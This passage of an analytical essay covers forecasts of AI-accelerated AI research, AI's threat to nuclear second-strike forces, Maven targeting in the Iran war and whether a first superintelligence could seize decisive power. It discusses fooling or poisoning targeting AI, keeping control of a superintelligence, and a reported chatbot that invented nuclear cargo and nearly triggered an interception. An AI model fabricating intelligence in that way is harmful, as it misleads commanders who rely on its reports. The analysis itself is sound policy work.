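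Even a large gap could close quickly. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap would close in a year and a 33-fold gap in a year and a half. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks suggested it would. If that continues, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI will take over research. But four months is a short period, and some of the tasks researchers set may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate at every length.

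### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A company's rate of progress is a more direct test of whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures. METR combined many tests, most with checkable answers, into one score for each Anthropic model. The best score had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 times, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9 times.

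METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so on this estimate AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

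The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then came to doubt them. He mainly disputes the estimates of Anthropic's own researchers, who reported in informal polls that AI made them as much as 12 times faster. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models, which he finds hard to believe.

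OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. They typically said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to use current AI rather than GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli calculates from this that researchers were about 1.3 times faster, but that overall progress was only 10 to 12 per cent faster. The question is useful here because it compares current AI with what researchers had when the acceleration began. But the answers came from a different company, whose models may help its researchers less. Tadepalli expects the true effect was somewhat larger.

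Google DeepMind's recovery is further evidence against a runaway lead. Many observers, Tadepalli included, had dismissed it as a contender because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to do their research. By November, DeepMind's public models were competitive again. This should have been difficult if help from AI already decided who was ahead, unless DeepMind's internal models were better than outsiders thought.

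### Computing power for experiments

The most common objection to the fourth premise is that AI researchers need a great deal of computing power to test their ideas. A million automated researchers sharing one data centre might spend most of their time waiting for results.

The simple model can show how much a limit on computing power matters. Suppose that researchers and computing power count equally, so that doubling either one alone multiplies research effort by about 1.41, the square root of 2. If *r* is 1.5 and the supply of computers is fixed, each doubling still needs 1.59 times as much research as the last, but the research goes only 1.41 times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 12 per cent longer than the one before, so progress gradually slows instead of exploding, even though *r* is well above 1.

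The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a new training method achieves the same result with half the computation, the same data centre can run twice as many experiments. Good researchers also waste fewer experiments. These savings have been large in the past, but they help only if small experiments remain informative. Some methods work only in very large models, and nobody can discover those without a lot of computation.

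Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks recent events have weakened the objection. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that if computing power were already a tight limit, extra labour from AI could not have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, because growth in computing power had not sped up. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the objection, though computing power could still become a tight limit later.

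His argument depends on a disputed fact. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more computers. By one estimate that he cites, twice the usual computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. If Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power, its experience is weaker evidence both that AI caused the acceleration and that research can accelerate without more computers. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how much computing power its experiments used.

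Davidson finds firmer support for the second premise. A moderate rise in the models' ability greatly increased the amount of useful research they could do. He thinks full automation of AI research is much closer than he had believed, but what happens afterwards "could go either way". He expects that automation would make progress two to three times faster even if progress did not keep accelerating.

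### Work that resists automation

Some parts of research may be hard to automate, and they would limit how fast research could go. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their usual pace, research could go at most ten times as fast. If people still had to do half, it could go at most twice as fast. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks therefore matter more than their small number suggests. Choosing a research direction takes up little of a researcher's week, but if only people can do it well, the rest of the work has to wait for them.

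Even the recent acceleration is clearest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* an acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that other kinds of task may not have sped up similarly.

Patel replies that AI research is itself largely checkable. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game or how many open problems it solves. Critic Cindy Wu responded that most of the difficulty is in finding measures that a model cannot game. This is a good point, but the measures do not have to be perfect, since human researchers have made rapid progress despite working with flawed benchmarks for decades.

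### From AI research to everything else

An AI superhuman at AI research might still lack what it needs to build a system that is good at everything. To train a negotiator, for example, it might need records of many negotiations and a way to tell which went well. Tadepalli notes that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time often make this argument, and that METR's report does not address it because METR studied only AI research.

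Patel answers that improvements in learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, for translation, but it also works for images and much else. Patel also paid for a study of what had improved the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better network designs, but most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating more of it artificially, which machine learning specialists can do without being experts in any other field. However, this evidence is about predicting text, and a model may predict text about negotiations very well without being good at negotiating.

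Greater intelligence cannot remove all the delays of physical testing. If a drug trial has to follow patients for two years, it takes two years however intelligent its designer is. New chip factories take years to build, and developers have to run a robot in real kitchens to find out what goes wrong there. A better designer could predict which trials would fail and skip them, and could run many others at once.

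The objection is much weaker for a software explosion, which needs no new factories or trials. The resulting system might therefore be superhuman first at work done entirely on computers, such as programming and intelligence analysis, and only later at work that depends on the physical world. At that first stage it would not yet be a full superintelligence, but it could worry a rival state almost as much.

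### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report changed many forecasters' minds. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported that experts say superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes three claims that people tend to combine: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then rapidly transform the world. METR's findings are relevant mainly to the first claim.

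The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that separates two milestones. A company with a "superhuman AI researcher" would do better relying on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought forward its forecasts for automated programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecast for the arrival of the superhuman researcher to 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected this and other revised forecasts. *AI researchers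 debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) recorded a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, and the more sceptical researcher Ege Erdil.

| Forecaster, 2026 | Forecast, if nobody deliberately slows development |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | Fully automated programming by mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| Kokotajlo, August | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
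| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November | Somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Patel, November | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Erdil, November | About 20% chance of AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion, before 2029; full automation around 2040 |

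Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues used gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the methods rely heavily on the same data from Anthropic. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. The model may have been badly wrong, or the 1.7-fold figure may be too high. METR itself called part of that figure a guess.

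The group's earlier predictions have done fairly well. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but a later date more likely than not. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the predicted quantities was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. But their November estimate of how much AI is speeding up research is five months ahead of the scenario. It is odd for the research speed-up to be ahead of schedule while the results are behind, which is another reason to treat the 1.7 with caution.

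Forecasters in general, however, have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of events and found that experienced geopolitical forecasters had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

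Forecasters can also overreact to such surprises. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March a new model reached about 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66), and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November METR's figure for public models had reached 27 hours. The tasks had changed and the companies' internal models may do better, but the January forecast no longer looks far off.

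Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, while Erdil puts it at 20 per cent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that governments need a workable plan either way. Even the lower estimate is high enough to justify preparing, as a defence ministry would for a war with a one-in-five chance of starting within two years.

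## Specialised AI and the nuclear balance

An AI system does not need to be general to threaten a nuclear power. Second-strike forces survive mainly because an attacker doesn't know where they are, and specialised AI is well suited to searching large amounts of data for a particular kind of object. A program that could reliably find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers might remove that country's ability to retaliate.

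Nine states now have nuclear weapons. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect China's arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. They also note that New START, a treaty that limited the American and Russian arsenals, has expired.

### Hunting a mobile launcher

Russia and China rely heavily on long-range missiles that move by road or rail. To destroy one, an attacker has to observe the area, combine the data, recognise the launcher and hit it before it moves.

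Radar satellites can see through cloud, unlike ordinary satellite cameras. *AI and ISR*, a forum post about AI and military intelligence, reports that a moderately sized group of radar satellites could plausibly keep an almost continuous watch on most of the areas where mobile missiles are likely to be.

Data fusion means combining data from different sensors. A blurred shape on a forest road is more likely to be a missile launcher if a military radio transmitted from the same spot and a fuel truck left the nearest base an hour earlier. The United States tried to automate some of this work in the late 1980s. According to Geist and Lohn, a research project used the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile launchers. The techniques were not good enough then, but image recognition has improved greatly since.

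Recognising missile launchers is difficult because they are rare. Suppose a region contains 100 launchers and 10,000 similar-looking lorries. A program that spots 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes only 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers would pick out 95 launchers and 100 lorries. More than half of the vehicles it picked out would be lorries, and it would miss five launchers.

The launcher may also have moved by the time a weapon arrives. At 30 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres if it can leave the road. After 30 minutes, the area is nine times as large. AI that cuts the delay from 30 minutes to ten by speeding up analysis could therefore make a strike far more practical without improving the weapon.

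In a RAND model that Geist and Lohn describe, an attacker whose warheads arrive in only ten minutes would still need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it, and even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away. The conventional option is especially destabilising because leaders could threaten it much more believably than a nuclear attack. But the attacker would have to station forces close to the launchers, where the defender would probably notice them. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree not to station forces that close.

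A disarming strike also has to succeed almost everywhere at once. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. At 95 per cent per launcher, the probability is less than 1 per cent.

### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than launchers because light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater. Navies search for them mainly by sound, and AI can help pick out a faint engine from the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships. But it cannot recognise a sound that the sensors did not record. A submarine that moves at 10 kilometres an hour and was last heard a day ago could be anywhere in about 180,000 square kilometres of ocean.

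AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) points out that submarines are vulnerable once detected. An attacker would still have to track them all in real time and destroy them within minutes. At the same time, it would have to destroy the mobile launchers and prevent the victim from firing as soon as it detected the attack. Succeeding at only one of these tasks would be of little use.

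AI might also help indirectly, by speeding up the research behind new sensors and weapons. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could produce better ways to detect submarines and launchers, more precise missiles, and defences against the few missiles that survive. This argument depends on AI that is good at research rather than on a specialised tracking program. A state would also have to build the sensors and place them in the ocean, which takes time and may be hard to hide.

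### Why doubt is enough

A tracking program does not have to work to be dangerous. Suppose a country's sensors report an incoming attack, and its leader thinks the report is true with probability *p*. The leader also thinks there is a probability *d* that a real attack would destroy the country's ability to retaliate. If losing that ability seems exactly as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake, launching immediately looks better than waiting when:

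*p* > 1 / (1 + *d*)

A leader who is certain that the forces would survive has a *d* of 0, so no warning would justify an immediate launch. If *d* is 10 per cent, the leader would launch once the warning seemed more than 91 per cent likely to be true. If *d* is 50 per cent, the threshold falls to 67 per cent. Most leaders would presumably consider an accidental nuclear war much worse than losing their deterrent, which raises these thresholds, but greater doubt about whether the forces would survive still lowers them.

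In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack. An officer or leader who thought Soviet missiles could survive a first strike would have had less reason to act on that report.

*d* is a belief about the rival's technology, so exaggerated claims can raise it as effectively as real progress. Even a state that doesn't intend to attack can't easily prove that it won't, and it could use the other side's fear to extract concessions in a crisis. The fear can also spread to states that were not the intended target. Geist and Lohn note that the United States wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of minor nuclear powers, while Russia and China worry that the same technology would eventually work on theirs.

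Russia's behaviour suggests that such fears affect what states build. It had planned to rely on mobile missiles and give up its large silo-based ones, but it developed a new silo missile, the Sarmat. A silo is an easy target, so Russia may have to fire the Sarmat before an incoming attack lands. Russia also developed a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast, using AI to evade defences. Russia was also worried about American missile defences, so AI is only part of the explanation.

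The Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong, in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, agrees that China and Russia are more exposed than the United States because they rely on mobile missiles. She thinks AI affects stability through nuclear weapons, conventional forces, a country's general economic and technological strength, the risk of escalation, and anxiety about falling behind. She gives fear a larger role than most American accounts do. A state that panics about a rival overtaking it may pay little attention to whether the technology works. Cai thinks states should pursue stability instead of advantage, but expects mistrust to make this difficult.

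Cai also sees a reason for optimism in shorter technological leads, which should make lasting dominance less likely. When Britain attacked China in 1839, it was decades or even centuries ahead technologically, whereas developing countries can now match some new technologies within a year or two. But in a crisis, a state that expects to catch up within a year may still fear a disarming strike before then.

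She is less convincing when she suggests that AI could work out a rival's intentions from large amounts of data, and so estimate how likely retaliation is. No state has ever retaliated with nuclear weapons, so there are no past cases to learn from.

### RAND's four futures

Much of the later discussion builds on Geist and Lohn's 2018 study, which drew on three workshops RAND held in May and June 2017. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants, including nuclear-security specialists and AI researchers, who considered how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Lohn sorted the participants' expectations about AI into four futures.

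| Future | What happens to AI | Effect on nuclear security |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Machines far surpass people | AI saves or destroys humanity, so nuclear weapons become a minor issue |
| Limited breakout | Ability jumps suddenly but remains below human level in some respects | New ways to track weapons and advise leaders, with new kinds of error |
| Incremental progress | Steady gains lead to much the same place | Much the same as limited breakout |
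| Plateau | Current methods stop improving | Little change, unless AI has already advanced a long way |

The participants also disagreed about what the two middle futures would mean. "Complacents" thought tracking weapons and judging escalation were too hard for AI, partly because data would be scarce. "Alarmists" thought even programs that barely worked would frighten rivals, and that leaders should keep AI out of nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" focused on how an enemy could trick an AI system.

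Geist and Lohn largely set superintelligence aside. They relied on Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence might emerge within hours or minutes and would then either solve humanity's problems, which would include preventing nuclear war, or destroy humanity, with nuclear weapons as just one of many ways to do so. Most AI experts at the time also did not think superintelligence was imminent.

This reasoning is weaker than it seems, because it leaves out the possibility of a superintelligence that obeys one government. It also leaves out the months or years before such a system exists, when a rival might use nuclear threats to stop its development. Rivals could fear that a superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, whether or not it actually could. Since forecasters now take seriously the chance of an intelligence explosion within a few years, a study looking ahead to 2040 could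 no longer treat superintelligence as a side issue.

The two middle futures have proved much more accurate. As Geist and Lohn expected, the systems of 2026 exceed people in some areas and fall well short in others, and progress has not levelled off. Their judgement that a sudden jump and steady progress would have similar consequences is more doubtful. A state that sees a rival get better at tracking its launchers over ten years can disperse them and change its routines, but it could do little about a jump that took two months.

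The complacents' argument is less reassuring than it was. Some of them thought a machine could judge nuclear escalation better than people only if it outperformed people generally, which made such a machine seem very distant in 2017. If general systems are now only a few years away, the same argument suggests that a capable adviser may be too.

### Decoys, deception and stronger retaliation

The defender can respond with inflatable launchers, heat sources and false radio traffic, which give a tracking program more false targets to reject. If the country in the earlier example added 300 decoys that the program spotted as often as real launchers and could not distinguish from them, the program's list would grow from 195 targets to about 480. At three warheads per target, the attacker would need more than 1,400 warheads to destroy 95 missiles.

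Camouflage also works against AI targeting. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Pentagon figures from 2024 showing that Maven, the US military's main AI targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Image recognition has probably improved since 2024, but armies will also learn to hide from it.

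An enemy can also deceive the program itself. Researchers have shown that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a program misclassify it. An enemy might instead corrupt the training data, for example by moving its launchers in a misleading pattern for years. At the second RAND workshop, a group of mostly nuclear-security specialists concluded that AI could track retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on programs that generate convincing fakes, thought defenders would always be able to fool the AI. Participants in the third workshop preferred to attack the sensors and communications the AI depended on.

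Deception can make a crisis safer or more dangerous. A country confident it can fool a rival's tracking program has less reason to launch early. But an aggressor that thinks it can fool a rival's early-warning program may be more willing to strike first.

AI can also strengthen retaliation directly. More reliable warning systems would cause fewer false alarms like the one in 1983, and an autonomous underwater weapon might reach its target after the government that launched it had been destroyed. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. One way would be to automate retaliation, so that it did not depend on a leader surviving and keeping their nerve. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", but chose one that passed the decision to officers in the field. Full automation would have deterred a surprise attack,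 but any malfunction could have been fatal.

For now, these obstacles make a successful disarming strike against Russia, China or the United States look very unlikely. But they do less to remove the doubt that leads to early launches, because a defender can't be sure its decoys work until an attacker has tried to see through them.

### Advice in a crisis

Geist and Lohn's second case was an AI adviser that recommends whether to escalate but does not control any weapons. They thought AI might play parts of military wargames at superhuman level by 2040, and that commanders would then treat its advice as at least equal to a human adviser's. Success in a game would be a poor reason for such trust, since a nuclear crisis has no fixed rules and the enemy may be trying to mislead the adviser. Workshop participants thought the riskiest time would be just after AI made a new capability possible, before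 people understood its faults.

An incident in spring 2026 fits that expectation. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) summarises a CNN report that an American special operations analyst asked a chatbot to examine the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented a shipment of nuclear weapon components bound for Iran, and US forces nearly intercepted the ship. The account comes from CNN's sources rather than a published investigation. If it is accurate, a simple mistake caused the danger, without the hacking or deception that worried many of the RAND participants.

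Leaving launch decisions to people would not solve this problem. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in sensors and intelligence systems can create false confidence in the information leaders receive. A president who makes the final decision alone could still base it on a report of cargo that does not exist.

An accurate AI adviser could make a crisis safer by correcting human mistakes or explaining a rival's actions. Geist and Lohn suggest that a state could share its adviser with the enemy, so that both sides knew which actions would lead to escalation. But the enemy could then act as aggressively as possible without triggering escalation, or try to manipulate the adviser.

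### Maven in the Iran war

The United States used AI for targeting on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines many of the steps needed to hunt a launcher. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that it gathers satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then helps commanders rank targets, choose a nearby unit and select weapons. After an attack, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days.

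The Pentagon's Maven system is hard to classify as narrow or general AI. It began in 2017 as a narrow system that searched drone footage for possible militant hideouts. In late 2024 the Pentagon added Claude, a general language model made by Anthropic. Maven as a whole is still a specialised product, but Claude could do many other jobs with new instructions.

Published accounts disagree about what Claude did in the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. The accounts may differ partly because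 people mean different things by "suggesting" a target. They also don't establish how much of Maven's speed came from the general model and how much from older software that put all the data on one screen.

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US databases still listed the site as a military compound, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst had noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

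AI's role in the strike is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, in which officials involved in an internal review said that relying too much on Maven was one of several failures. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

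These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people could have put the wrong record into the database and others could then have trusted Maven to catch the mistake. Maven also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, leaving less time for anyone else to notice. The same combination would be much more dangerous in a nuclear warning system, where leaders have minutes to decide and may assume that the software has already checked the data.

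The war was also a rough test of whether AI-assisted forces can find and destroy an enemy's missiles. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July the US commander had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran kept attacking. In November, *הערכת המודיעין שסותרת את ההצהרות על "השמדה"* (בן ארי, 2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, cited an American estimate that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left, at least half its pre-war stock. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* adds that officials found the exact number hard to track.

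This does not mean that half of Iran's original missiles survived. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes*, Iran preserved important weapons factories and could replace some of what it lost. The stock also includes stored missiles, which are a different problem from mobile launchers. Even so, the United States and Israel had months to search a country without nuclear weapons, and could correct their mistakes by attacking again. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have minutes. If only 1 per cent of China's 600 or so warheads survived, China could still fire about six in return.

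## Would the first superintelligence give its owner decisive power?

The defences that protect nuclear forces from today's AI might not hold against a superintelligence. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the first project to build one could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals and stay dominant. He thought this most likely if going from human-level AI to superintelligence took days or weeks, because a competitor a few months behind would have no time to catch up. If it took decades, several projects would probably get there at about the same time.

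Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main comparison was the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far newer technology defeated Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground campaign. He expected automated research to produce decades of military progress in a few years. He thought a country one or two years ahead might then have an advantage like the coalition's, and might even be able to disarm a nuclear power.

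The argument has five premises:

1. One side builds a superintelligence clearly before anyone else.
2. Its lead lasts long enough to be useful.
3. The system's abilities quickly turn into weapons, wealth or influence.
4. These overcome rivals' defences, including nuclear retaliation.
5. The leader keeps control of the system.

All five have to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be only 33 per cent. But they are connected. For example, a very fast intelligence explosion would make a clear lead more likely but leave the leader less time to check that the system was under control.

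A monopoly on a powerful technology has failed to bring dominance before. The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of much of eastern Europe. The United States built bombs slowly and had no more than a few dozen for most of that time.

### The gap between the United States and China

In late 2026, the best AI models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they were some months behind the best American models on sale. American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so the full gap was probably larger.

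The gap in computing power is easier to measure. The United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, attributes China's growing deficit to US export controls on chips. But the US government has since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. Two CNAS researchers think this threatens a key American advantage, according to the institute's *Sharper* (2026).

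Whether a few months matter depends on how strongly AI research feeds on itself. Suppose a rival starts six months late and follows the same path as the leader, whose software takes six months to double in quality for the first time. In the simple model of the feedback loop, where *r* measures the returns to research, the leader's advantage changes as follows:

| | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
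|---|---|---|---|
| How much better the leader's software is after 6 months | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| After 26 months | About 29 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |

The same six-month delay could therefore become an enormous gap or shrink until it hardly mattered. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, so today's gap is weak evidence about whether a lead would last.

### Distillation and theft

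A rival can also copy the leader's results instead of repeating its research. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The technique is common and often legitimate, but American companies accuse Chinese ones of using it without permission. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, no more than a busy customer might generate.

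Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. The White House made the accusation official in an April memo, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes.

It is less clear how much distillation helps. The White House concedes in its memo that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. An analysis in Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure the gain, which probably varies with the skill being copied. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

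Rivals can distil a model only if they can question it, so they would have to steal a superintelligence that a company kept to itself. They might succeed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of essays, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run stolen models. With a fifth of the leader's computing power, a thief could run about a fifth as many copies.

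China might even prefer to come second. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, suggests in the same volume that its leaders could let American companies do the expensive exploration, collect the results through espionage and then use AI more effectively. A follower can also be dangerous without catching up. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues that the United States should judge Chinese systems by the harm they could do as well as by how far behind they are.

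### From ability to weapons

A country needs more than a good design to field a better weapon. In his essay for the RAND volume, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon imagines an AGI with brilliant ideas for drone swarms. People would still have to build factories, organise production and train units, and each stage would involve thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains would go to whichever country used AI to reform its arms industry, and that success would depend more on the country's politics than on its AI.

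Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made a similar point in an interview for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper. He compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this reasoning to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because many owners at first simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and only later redesigned the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would include much of what armies do.

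Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. People became powerful mainly by building technology, and a superintelligence's opponents would have technology too, including AI of their own. They doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their view of forecasting has held up fairly well so far, since Pruet and colleagues put AI's accuracy at about the level of experts. But AI reached that level only recently and may yet surpass it.

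One reply is that states adopt technology faster when they feel threatened. During the Second World War, American car makers switched to producing tanks and aircraft within a year or two. The Pentagon was using Maven in a major war little more than a year after adding a general language model to it. A superintelligence could also do much of the reorganising itself, by designing factories, writing training manuals and running robots. This would remove many of the delays Fearon describes, though a government would first have to give it the authority to do this work.

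### Cyberattacks

Ability should turn into power soonest in cyberattacks, because they need no new factories. In September, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not yet seen attacks rise as fast as software makers were fixing flaws, but one of its senior officials expected AI to help attackers first, because defenders cannot use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

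By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The agency's head had made much the same point earlier that month, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He also noted that AI was helping defenders, such as the developers of the Linux kernel, who fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a single month.

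Speed and low cost can matter a great deal even when the methods are not new. If each attempt to break into an organisation has a 1 per cent chance of success, a criminal who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting in, and one who makes 500 has a 99 per cent chance. But someone trying to disarm a country has to succeed almost everywhere at once, so being able to repeat attempts cheaply is much less useful.

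The November finding also mostly concerned attackers using cheap or illicitly obtained models, so it is weak evidence about what a government could do with a secret and far more capable system. In December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that progress in the leading models had changed the risks for every organisation.

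### War against a perfect intelligence

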